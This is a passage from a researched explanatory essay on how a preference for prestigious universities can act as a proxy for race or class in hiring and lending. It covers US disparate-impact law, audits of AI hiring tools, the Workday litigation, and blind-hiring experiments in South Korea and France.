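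Upstart later stopped grouping universities by their students' average entrance-test scores and adjusted its model so that institutions serving minorities, as a group, were not at a disadvantage. At the end of 2020, it agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil-rights law firm, Relman Colfax, review its lending. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants, so it looked for alternative models that would narrow the gap. When the review ended in 2024, the firm and Upstart still disagreed about whether an alternative was accurate enough to adopt. No court ruled on whether Upstart had discriminated.

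The student-loan company Earnest settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office after a government investigation. Its model for refinancing loans used the *cohort default rate*, the US Department of Education's figure for how often a school's former students default. This rate differs from prestige, but using either means judging a borrower by her school. According to the settlement filed in court, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest used the rate until September 2017, and this made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for such effects and that staff could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm.

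Some rejected applicants may not have known that their school had counted against them. Earnest's staff chose rejection reasons from a menu, and the office alleged that versions of the menu omitted educational factors the models used, such as school rank. Staff picked another reason instead.

Earnest denied these allegations and settled for $2.5 million in July 2025 without admitting any of them, so no court decided whether they were true. The settlement doesn't give the size of the racial gap or report a regression with and without race. Even if the gap was as the office described, the default rate may not have been a proxy for race under the regression test. It might have predicted repayment equally well among borrowers of the same race and still have harmed Black and Hispanic applicants more.

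The settlement's terms go further than the main allegation. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) mentions that Earnest will stop using the cohort default rate. The settlement itself also bars Earnest from using school rank in any current or future model. Neither ban applies to other lenders.

### Fagan's test for proxies

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities may still consider how race has affected an applicant's life, for example if it led her to show courage. But the Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." Fagan argues that almost everything a university considers is correlated with race, including test scores and the applicant's high school, and that the law has no clear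 test for when using such a variable amounts to using race.

He proposes one that doesn't depend on motive. The decision-maker must first state a lawful goal that others can measure, such as loan repayment. A court then compares the available ways to achieve it. If two models predict repayment equally well, the lender should use the one with less "proxy power", which depends on how closely its variables track the protected trait and how much they contribute to the prediction. An employer whose model is just as accurate without the university's name would have to remove the name.

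Fagan is stricter about near-perfect substitutes for race. Suppose a fifth of a university's applicants come from high schools so segregated that the school's name reveals their race. If the university knows this and still uses the name when grades and test scores would serve the same purpose, he thinks a court could treat that choice as intentional discrimination. By this reasoning, a screener that marks applicants down for "Howard" would be harder to defend than one that gives a small bonus for "MIT".

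His test is harder to apply when removing a proxy makes the model slightly less accurate. He suggests that lawmakers could eventually cap proxy power, perhaps at 5%. He measures proxy power by how much better a model predicts the outcome when race is added. If a model explains 65% of the variation in repayment without race and 70% with it, its proxy power is 5%.

This measure is seriously flawed because it counts only what race adds to the information the model already has. In Fagan's divorce example, surnames and joint accounts predict default perfectly, so adding marital status can't improve the prediction. The bank's model would score zero and pass, even though all it does is detect divorce. Fagan also describes a cruder measure that multiplies each variable's correlation with the trait by its importance in the model. It would flag the bank's model, though he warns that it can be inaccurate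 too.

The ruling concerned university admissions, and Fagan's extension of its reasoning to employers and lenders is a proposal, not current law. The proposal could also lead to disputes like the one between Upstart and its reviewers, because both sides would need to agree on what counts as equally accurate, and an employer who hires for "fit" may never have defined accuracy.

Fagan would have the person bringing the case find a better model, because he doesn't trust employers to search hard for alternatives to their own. Beth might show, for instance, that a work test predicts performance as well as the university's name and is less closely linked to race. To do that, she would need data on the employer's applicants or a realistic substitute, and Fagan's proposal depends on whether she can get it.

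## When a preference for prestige is unlawful

The idea of disparate impact in American law comes from a real employer's high-school diploma requirement. Until 1965, the electricity company Duke Power employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the Labor Department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in any other department. When the company ended this policy, it required anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor to have finished high school. It later let existing employees qualify by passing two general aptitude tests instead.

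In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for them in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971, reproduced by FindLaw). The Court didn't dispute a lower court's finding that Duke Power had no intention to discriminate. The company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But the Court held that a requirement that shuts out a racial group and has no demonstrated connection to the job is unlawful even if the employer had good intentions.

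Duke Power had never studied whether a diploma predicted good work. A vice president testified only that the company expected the requirement to improve the workforce in general. White employees hired without diplomas before the rule kept doing their jobs well and winning promotions. Their record is better evidence than most firms have about the people their rules exclude.

The Court called diplomas and tests "useful servants" and did not forbid them or require employers to prefer less qualified people. It left open whether an employer could justify a requirement by the jobs that new staff might later be promoted to. An employer who prefers Anna because he thinks she will make a good manager might use this justification, but he would need evidence that MIT graduates make better managers.

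### The three steps in American law

Disparate impact is now part of the text of Title VII, the section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The Supreme Court had made these cases easier for employers to win in 1989, and Congress reversed part of that decision in 1991, as HR-Guide's *EEO* explains. A case now has up to three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
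2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", in the words that the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* quotes from the statute.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. vLex's *Disparate Impact* describes an earlier version of this step.

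At the second step, the employer must prove that the preference is job-related rather than just offer a plausible reason. The U.S. Code (2010) defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion, so the employer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

A language model that reads the whole application and gives "MIT" some unknown weight is harder to identify as a practice than a list of approved universities, but that probably doesn't protect the employer. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a bank had no fixed rule for promotions and left them to its supervisors' discretion. The Supreme Court held that claimants can challenge such discretion for its effects, just as they can challenge a fixed rule. Title VII also lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if she can show that its parts can't be separated.

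An employer can't necessarily make up for a discriminatory screen later in the hiring process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written promotion exam at about 68% of the rate of white candidates. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that this result was a complete defence. According to FindLaw's summary, the Supreme Court disagreed, because the people who failed the exam had still lost their chance at promotion. An employer who uses a school list to reject Beth therefore can't answer her claim just by showing that the group it hired was balanced.

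### When courts have accepted degree requirements

Since *Griggs*, courts have rejected some education requirements and upheld others. In *United States v. Georgia Power* (1973), a federal appeals court struck down another electricity company's diploma rule. The company wanted workers who could read its manuals, and the court suggested that a reading test would measure that ability more directly.

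Courts have been more willing to accept education requirements when a bad hire could endanger the public. In *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), a Black applicant challenged the airline's requirement that flight officers have a college degree and 500 hours of flying time. United argued that graduates coped better with its demanding classroom training. The appeals court accepted that argument and held that the employer's burden is lighter when a job takes great skill and hiring an unqualified person carries great risks. Another appeals court used similar reasoning in *Davis v. City of Dallas* (1985) to uphold a rule requiring police recruits to have 45 hours of college credit, about a year and a half of study.

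Professional training can also justify a requirement. In *Merwine v. Board of Trustees* (1985), an appeals court upheld a university's rule that its librarians have a master's degree in library science from an accredited programme.

These cases are about whether people had a credential, not how prestigious the institution that granted it was. The librarians' rule comes closest to a school list, but accreditation depends on a programme's quality, and many ordinary universities have it. An employer who considers only graduates of twenty famous universities would need to explain why graduates of a university just outside that group can't analyse data.

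He might have to justify the cutoff itself. The Justice Department's brief comes from a dispute over a running test for transit police in Philadelphia, which far more men than women passed. The appeals court ruled that the passing mark had to reflect the minimum ability needed for the job. The transit authority eventually showed that it did, and won. Evidence that MIT graduates are better analysts on average doesn't show that Framingham State graduates fall below the minimum. Some other appeals courts have not set such a strict standard.

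### A school list compared with a small bonus

Suppose the employer interviews only graduates of twenty listed universities. The data analyst job has 200 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Forty applicants in group A and 12 in group B went to a listed university. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, so the selection-rate ratio is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign (the four-fifths rule).

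A gap like this could still be chance. A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount of random variation one would expect, using the combined selection rate of 52 out of 300, or 0.173:

0.08 / √[0.173 × 0.827 × (1/200 + 1/100)] ≈ 1.73

These numbers alone wouldn't reach 1.96, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, the result would be 2.44, which would. A small employer could therefore use the same list as a large one and be much less likely to face a successful claim.

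Suppose this time that Anna and Beth both belong to group B. Anna is one of the 12 who get an interview and Beth is one of the 88 who don't. Beth still has a possible claim, because the list excludes a larger share of group B than of group A.

A bonus for famous universities has a much smaller effect than a list. In the table, which uses invented pass rates, graduates of listed universities pass the screen more often than other applicants, but pass rates are otherwise the same in both groups.

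| Rule | Listed universities: pass rate | Other universities: pass rate | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School list | 100% | 0% | 20% | 12% | 0.60 |
| Small bonus, many pass | 40% | 30% | 32% | 31.2% | 0.98 |
| Large bonus, few pass | 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 0.74 |

With these shares of applicants from listed universities, the ratio drops below 0.8 only if graduates of those universities are more than six times as likely to pass as other applicants. A model that adds 0.3 to Anna's score will rarely have such a large effect, but it could if all her rivals' scores are close together near a high cutoff.

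The four-fifths rule is only a warning sign, so staying above it doesn't make a practice lawful. In a large enough sample, even the small bonus produces a statistically significant gap. With 40,000 applicants in group A and 20,000 in group B, the test statistic is about 1.98. A court might then have to decide whether a difference of 0.8 percentage points is large enough to matter.

If Beth can show a disparity, the employer has to show that the list is relevant to this job. He might cite the study of student consulting teams, but it would show little about data analysts and nothing about why the list stops at twenty universities. A study of his own analysts would be stronger evidence, if he had hired enough people from unlisted universities for a comparison.

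Beth could then propose an alternative, such as asking applicants to analyse a sample dataset, but she would need to check that it didn't make the disparity worse. A test isn't automatically fairer than a credential. In one case that the Supreme Court mentions in *Griggs*, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The ratio of those pass rates is about 0.10, far worse than the school list's 0.6. A general intelligence test would be a poor alternative if it had a similar effect.

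### How an audit can miss the disparity

The result also depends on which applicants the auditor groups together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning, and the vendor's models recommended some applicants to the employer. The games did not collect information on where applicants had studied.

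The researchers pooled all the applications and found that the models recommended 58.3% of those from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers also pooled the results and found no cause for concern.

The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

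| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group's applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Group members who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns can cancel out in the total, but the finance employer is still excluding Black applicants from its jobs. A preference for prestige could follow a similar pattern, since a model might give a university's name more weight for a consultancy job than for a warehouse job.

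These figures leave out the roughly 60% of applicants who didn't report their race. The researchers think they missed some affected positions as a result. They also had no measure of who would have done the job well, so they couldn't tell whether the disparities were justified or whether the vendor could have built a less discriminatory model. Adverse impact is enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

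Another audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), gave 14 language models pairs of applications that were identical except for names suggesting a Black or a white candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, selected candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. The 13 newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points.

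That is useful evidence about disparate treatment, which is unlawful whichever race it favours. But both applicants in each pair went to the same school, so the audit could not detect the effect of a preference for certain schools. A model could treat Black and white graduates of Framingham State identically and still reject Black applicants at a higher rate because a smaller share of them went to MIT.

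### Rejection by the same software everywhere

Bommasani's team also looked at people who applied to several positions that the same vendor's models screened. Among those who applied to four, 10% were rejected for all four. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected for all ten. As a rough comparison, if every position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four and only about one in 6,000 for all ten.

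The researchers then compared the results more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and again found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They didn't find this in data from an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Those firms didn't all use the same vendor, and repeated rejections were about as common as one would expect from independent decisions. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, including the kinds of jobs and countries they cover.

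The vendor reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, which helps explain why one rejection tended to predict the next. Beth's university stays on her record for longer than that, because she can't retake her degree. If many employers used models that marked down Framingham State, applying to more of them would help her less than if each judged her independently.

She might still have a good chance somewhere. In a simulation where 939 of the applicants applied for every position, each was recommended by at least 52 of 495 models. But when they could apply only for positions similar to those they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to cut the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

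People disagree about whether shared software wrongs the applicants it repeatedly rejects. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms with identical rankings won't all reject the same people if each hires the best candidate still available. Once one firm hires Anna, Beth moves up the other firms' lists. This is less reassuring when the software applies a fixed cutoff, as the pymetrics models did in the researchers' analysis, because if Beth scores below the cutoff, she stays below it however many other people find jobs.

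American discrimination law doesn't address repeated rejection as such, so Beth would still have to show harm to a protected group.

### Can the software company be liable?

*Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American case on AI hiring, may help decide whether applicants can sue the software vendor as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that he was rejected for all of the more than 100 jobs he applied for through its platform, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He also alleged that Workday's tools used pymetrics assessments.

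Workday argued that federal employment law did not cover it because it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that an employer's agents can be liable under federal law, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants. By contrast, a spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

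Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know that it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination without that knowledge, which meant that nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor was.

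Mobley's CV listed Morehouse College. Lin accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly infer his race from his degree and his age from his graduation year, 1995. But being able to infer a trait doesn't show an intention to discriminate, and she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination while allowing his disparate-impact claims to continue. At that stage she had to assume his allegations were true, so her decision isn't a finding that the software discriminated.

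In May 2025, the court provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim against Workday. In June 2026, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply even to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters there, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). She also allowed a claim that the software used gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked in September to represent much larger groups of applicants.

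Workday opposed this in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of them. Employers choose whether to switch on the features the plaintiffs challenge. Workday says that 112 employers had switched one on and nearly 500 had not, and that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from both groups.

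If that is right, it weakens the claim that the AI caused the rejections. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection have usually been rejected a lot, so their experiences don't show whether the features changed the overall odds. Comparing all applicants to both sets of employers would be more informative. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

Another obstacle to the age claim is Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law lets only existing employees, not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed, although a California district court disagreed in 2017. The dispute also matters for school lists, because an employer who prefers recent graduates of certain universities may exclude older applicants.

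### The federal retreat and the states

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC deleted its guidance on disparate impact from hiring software. Later that year, the EEOC told staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding.

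However, an executive order can't repeal a statute, so the three steps are still in Title VII. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) points out that private claimants and state agencies can still use disparate impact, as Massachusetts did against the student lender Earnest. In practice, the order means that Beth can expect little help from the federal government and would probably have to find her own lawyer, and an expert to analyse the employer's data.

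Where Beth lives therefore matters more. California's rules on automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law and define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. A university's name could meet that definition in some cases, Howard's more easily than MIT's. Employers must also keep the systems' data for four years, so Beth would have data to analyse.

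Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The law explicitly forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups but does not mention universities. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover automated hiring tools.

By contrast, Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact isn't enough to prove that intent. A school list adopted in good faith would probably not break that law, but Beth could still bring a claim in Texas under Title VII.

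Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 requiring developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. In 2025, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 so they could reconsider it, so employers there need to check its current form. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's law in the same order.

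Connecticut now bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but these audits can have the same blind spot as the pymetrics analysis. Bommasani's group interprets the city's guidance as allowing auditors to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

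### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their makers and users will have to meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

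The Act doesn't forbid a preference for famous universities, but the EU's older equality laws could, because they prohibit indirect discrimination. If a rule puts people of one ethnic origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

British law has a similar test, and the Supreme Court applied it to a degree requirement in *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012). Terence Homer, a former police officer, gave legal advice to police forces. He had no law degree, but his experience was enough when he was hired. His employer later introduced a career structure that required a law degree for the top grade. Homer was 61 and due to retire at 65, so he couldn't have finished a degree part-time soon enough to benefit.

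The Court of Appeal thought that his problem was his approaching retirement, not his age, because anyone about to leave the job for any reason would have been in the same position. The Supreme Court disagreed. People in their sixties were approaching retirement because of their age, so the requirement put them at a particular disadvantage even though it applied to everyone.

The employer could still win by showing that the requirement was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as recruiting and keeping good staff. The Supreme Court sent this question back to the employment tribunal, noting that a requirement might be justified for new recruits but not for people already doing the job. An employer who introduced a school list for promotions would face the same difficulty, because they would already know how well their staff worked and would have little reason to judge them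 by where they had studied.

An American claimant has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but in Britain the employer has to prove that the rule is proportionate, and the tribunal considers possible alternatives when deciding whether it has. A British employer will therefore struggle to justify the list if a work sample would have served just as well.

Neither country's main discrimination law protects class, so Beth can't bring a claim in either just because a list disadvantages people from poor families. Some other legal systems protect similar traits. A 1958 convention of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, covers employment discrimination based on "social origin". Employment laws in Australia and South Africa list the same trait, and Quebec's human-rights charter protects "social condition". South Korea's law goes further and lists the university a person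 attended.

The strength of a claim based on social origin may depend on which universities are on the list. Among students with the same test scores, family income makes little difference to who attends MIT, so a preference for MIT alone would be easier to defend than a preference for colleges that favor the children of alumni in admissions.

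## What happens when the school's name is hidden

Blinding means hiding information, such as the school's name, from whoever makes the decision. An employer who overrates MIT can't favor its graduates if he doesn't know which applicants went there. But he also loses whatever true information the name carried and has to rely more on the rest of the application.

### What the employer gains and loses

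Suppose half the applicants come from MIT and half from Framingham State, and the employer gives them all the rough test. Anna, from MIT, and Beth, from Framingham State, both score 1. If he could see their universities, he would estimate Anna's ability at 0.75 and Beth's at 0.5. Without the names of the universities, his best estimate for both is about 0.64.

His estimates become slightly less accurate. In this example, their average squared error rises from 0.50 to about 0.515. The increase is small because ability varies much more within each university than between universities.

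Blinding can improve the ranking if the employer was giving the name too much weight. The screener that put Anna 0.3 ahead because of her university was off by 0.05 after the rough test and by 0.20 after the good one. Hiding the name would raise the error to 0.25 after the rough test but cut it to 0.10 after the good one. As a rough rule, blinding makes the ranking more accurate when the excess weight is greater than the warranted weight. Someone who objects even to accurate reliance on prestige may want blinding anyway.

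### South Korea's public sector

South Korea has tried blinding on a large scale. In July 2017, the government told 332 public institutions to stop asking job applicants for a photograph or for information unrelated to the job. That included their appearance, family background and the names of schools they had attended, according to Jung in *Korea begins 'blind hiring' for all public jobs*. Another 149 institutions under local governments were to follow a month later. Employers could still ask about anything the job required, such as a security guard's eyesight.

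Institutions also removed grades and English scores from application forms, according to *군 인적자원 채용제도 개선에 관한 연구* (정 and 박, 2019), a study of military recruitment. They had to rely on job-related tests and interviews instead. Hiding grades and scores is different from hiding the university's name, because grades and scores are evidence about the individual.

Interviewers are not allowed to see or ask about an applicant's schooling. An explanatory sheet, *블라인드 채용 설명 자료* (2025), also requires them to interrupt applicants who try to bring up a famous relative or a privileged upbringing. Under one set of screening criteria, *입사지원서 및 증빙자료 내 블라인드 채용 위반사항 검토기준*, reviewers reject anyone whose application reveals their university, even indirectly. Applicants can still write that they studied mechanical engineering at "00 University" and name their past employers.

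Cho (2026), in *Should academic info be excluded in the hiring process?*, gives figures for hires at 223 public institutions and state-owned companies, but names no source for them:

| Share of hires | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates of the top three universities (Seoul National, Korea and Yonsei) | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Graduates of universities outside the capital region | 43.7% | 53.1% |
| Women | 34% | 39% |

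Blinding probably doesn't explain all of this, because the government introduced hiring quotas for regional graduates at about the same time. The top three universities are all in Seoul, so a regional quota would reduce their share of hires even if interviewers could see school names.

In 2016, graduates of the top three universities made up 8% of all hires and about 14% of hires who had not come from a regional university. If the second proportion had stayed the same, the growth in regional hires alone would have cut their share of all hires to about 6.7%, a drop half the size of the actual one. Blinding may have caused some of the regional growth and some of the remaining fall, but other changes may also have contributed. Public institutions had been adopting competency-based hiring since 2015, according to 장's *공공기관 채용 정책의 변화와 시사점*, and graduates of the top universities may have become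 less interested in public jobs.

Cho also describes a 2023 study by the Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training, which found that academic background had less influence on who got public jobs immediately after the rule took effect. Its influence then fluctuated without a lasting decline. The researchers suggested that employers had gradually found indirect ways to infer the academic background they could no longer ask about.

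The regional quota used to be a recommendation, but the law now requires public institutions outside the capital region to take at least 35% of their new staff from regional graduates, according to 이데일리's *지방 공공기관 신규채용 10명 중 7명 '지방대 출신'* (2026). In 2025, regional graduates made up 71.3% of the 17,871 people hired by 184 of these institutions, 황 (2026) reports in *비수도권 공공기관 지역인재 채용률 71.3%*. That is double the minimum, so the quota can't be the only reason. These institutions may also get a lot of local applicants.

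Quotas and blinding can also conflict, since an institution has to know where applicants studied to fill a regional quota. Kim Bo-kyung similarly reports in *Blind Recruitment, How Do You Know If Someone Is Young?* that institutions struggled to meet a quota for young recruits because they couldn't consider applicants' ages. One solution is for an administrator to record this information and apply the quota without showing interviewers the records. The employer could also use these records to check whether blinding had changed who got hired.

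### Complaints and exemptions

Some employers complained that blind hiring gave them poorly matched recruits. *Turns out knowing little about a job applicant is less than ideal* (Kim Nam-jun, 2023) quotes a manager who said that highly educated recruits could end up in repetitive jobs, and that turnover among new employees had once reached 26%. A 2020 study by the Korea Institute of Public Finance found that more people left some state-owned companies in 2017 than in 2013.

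This is weak evidence against hiding a university's name. The rule started only halfway through 2017, and many other things could have changed in four years. One of the mismatches in Kim's article was a man in his late forties who got a junior job, and his age surprised his employer. Employers worried about overqualified recruits could ask how much education applicants have without asking where they got it.

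Research institutes had a better case for seeing applicants' university names. In 2023, 39 government-run institutes abandoned blind hiring on President Yoon Suk Yeol's orders. A physicist's publications and laboratory work are good evidence of what she can do, but they are hard to describe without revealing where she did the work. Park Nam-gi, an emeritus professor of education whom Cho interviewed, expects research employers to work out applicants' universities from their research history even if the names are hidden.

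### Extending the rule to private employers

The 2017 rule doesn't cover private employers, but the National Human Rights Commission has investigated hiring at ten private universities. It found that nine of them showed interviewers where applicants for staff jobs had studied, according to Asia Economy's *Educational Discrimination Must Be Improved in Private University Staff Hiring*. The universities replied that interviewers wanted the information and that it could help them judge an applicant's sincerity, but the Commission called the practice discriminatory.

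In August 2026, news emerged of an internal guideline at the defence company Hanwha Aerospace that resembled the school lists discussed earlier. It limited experienced hires in Seoul and nearby Pangyo to graduates of 11 Korean universities and about 100 foreign ones. The labour ministry began investigating in September, according to *아직도 학벌로 채용차별?* (박, 2026). The company says the guideline was one employee's mistake and that nobody applied it.

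Private employers may still ask where an applicant studied. The bill mentioned earlier would ban the question, as the law already does for details such as height, weight and marital status, according to The Asia Business Daily. Campaigners were still calling for the change in November 2026.

Park would rather limit the share of successful candidates from any one university, perhaps to 5%. This would have made little difference across the 223 public institutions as a whole, where the top three universities together supplied 5.3% of hires in 2019. It would matter much more at a company that hires mainly from a few universities. Unlike blinding, a cap lets employers use the name as evidence, but they might have to reject a strong candidate because her university had already reached the limit.

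### Hiding high schools from universities

South Korea also hides the names of applicants' high schools from some university evaluators. In holistic admissions, evaluators consider grades, activities and teachers' comments instead of relying mainly on the national exam. Critics thought the evaluators favoured applicants from exam schools, which select their pupils, charge fees and offer more advanced courses. In 2019, the government responded by requiring universities to hide the name and type of each applicant's school throughout the process.

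*Is Masking Information a Path to Equity?* (Byun and Bastedo, 2025) reports interviews with 51 admissions officers and professors at 14 of the country's most selective universities. All 51 criticised the policy.

One reason was that evaluators could often still tell what type of school an applicant had attended. Transcripts listed courses and teaching hours, and unusually long hours of foreign languages indicated a foreign-language high school. Evaluators couldn't tell which school it was, but one said that the type "sticks out a mile". Transcripts also included class averages and standard deviations. Trainers explained that a high average with a small spread often meant a school full of strong students.

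Some professors used these clues to adjust their ratings. One preferred an applicant in the fourth of nine bands at a foreign-language school over one in the top band at an ordinary school. Most admissions officers thought such adjustments were too simple because exam schools vary in quality, but they didn't have a much better method.

Some adjustment is reasonable, because a class rank or an A graded on a curve means more if the classmates were strong. But with masked transcripts, evaluators could most easily guess how strong the classmates were when the applicant came from a specialised exam school. For other schools, they often couldn't tell whether an applicant had done few activities because she lacked drive or because her school offered hardly any, so applications from poorly resourced schools looked weak. Some officers also feared having to defend an unusual choice, and leaned towards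 exam-school applicants as a "safer bet".

Byun and Bastedo conclude that the masking policy helped applicants from exam schools and hurt those from rural and poorer schools, whom it was meant to protect. Their interviews are good evidence of how evaluators reasoned, but the researchers had no admissions records to show who got in. They found their interviewees through alumni networks and referrals, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. They also report that exam schools, about 10% of all high schools, supplied 60% of the students Seoul National University admitted holistically in 2022. The government had already adopted the policy by then, and without a figure from before the policy, we can't tell whether masking raised or lowered the share.

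They recommend giving evaluators more information about each school instead. In an earlier experiment by Bastedo and Nicholas Bowman, admissions officers were more likely to accept a low-income applicant from a school with few resources when they had detailed information about the school. An employer could do the same for Beth by finding out what Framingham State's economics course covers and how strictly it is graded.

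### The French trial of anonymous CVs

A French trial that hid names, addresses and similar details, but not universities, also hurt people it was meant to help. In 2010 and 2011, the public employment service offered to anonymise the CVs it sent to employers. About 1,000 firms agreed, and the economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon compared firms randomly chosen to get anonymous CVs with those that got ordinary ones. Candidates from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods had about a 1 in 10 chance of an interview with an ordinary CV, but about 1 in 22 with an anonymous one.

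The firms had volunteered, and many may already have been keen to interview such candidates, but they couldn't favour them once the CVs were anonymous. Employers may also have been making allowances for weaknesses in these candidates' CVs. A year without work looks less damaging if the reader knows the applicant lives somewhere with few jobs. Anonymous CVs might have worked better at firms that were biased against these candidates, but such firms had little reason to volunteer.

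### Masking a CV for a language model

Deleting "MIT" from Anna's CV is much easier than deleting every detail from which a language model could infer it. She might mention writing for *The Tech* (MIT's student newspaper), living in Cambridge, Massachusetts, or majoring in "Course 14" (MIT's name for economics). A busy recruiter could easily miss the reference to Course 14, but a model may have been trained on enough text about MIT to recognise it, much as some models apparently inferred applicants' race from their colleges.

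An applicant's past employers can also reveal their university. Suppose 20% of the MIT applicants have interned at a certain bank, compared with 2% of those from Framingham State. If half the applicants come from each university, someone who lists the internship is 91% likely to have gone to MIT, and someone who doesn't is 45% likely. After the rough test, a model that used these odds would put a former intern about 0.11 ahead of another applicant with the same score, even if the internship was worthless as experience. That is nearly half of the original gap of 0.25, but it would also put the few Framingham State graduates who had interned at the bank ahead of MIT graduates with the same score who hadn't.

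Writing style is a less obvious clue to an applicant's school. Graduates of one university may write similar cover letters because its careers office gives them the same template. A model trained on a firm's past hiring decisions could learn to favour that template without anyone at the firm noticing.

An employer could hide more than the school's name, but would lose useful evidence. If every employer, club and place were removed, the model would have little left to judge except job titles and dates. Some details that are correlated with attending a famous university are also useful in themselves. In the Chinese survey described earlier, employers could learn a good deal about graduates' exam ability from items such as scholarships and English tests. An employer who wants to ignore prestige may still want to know about that ability.

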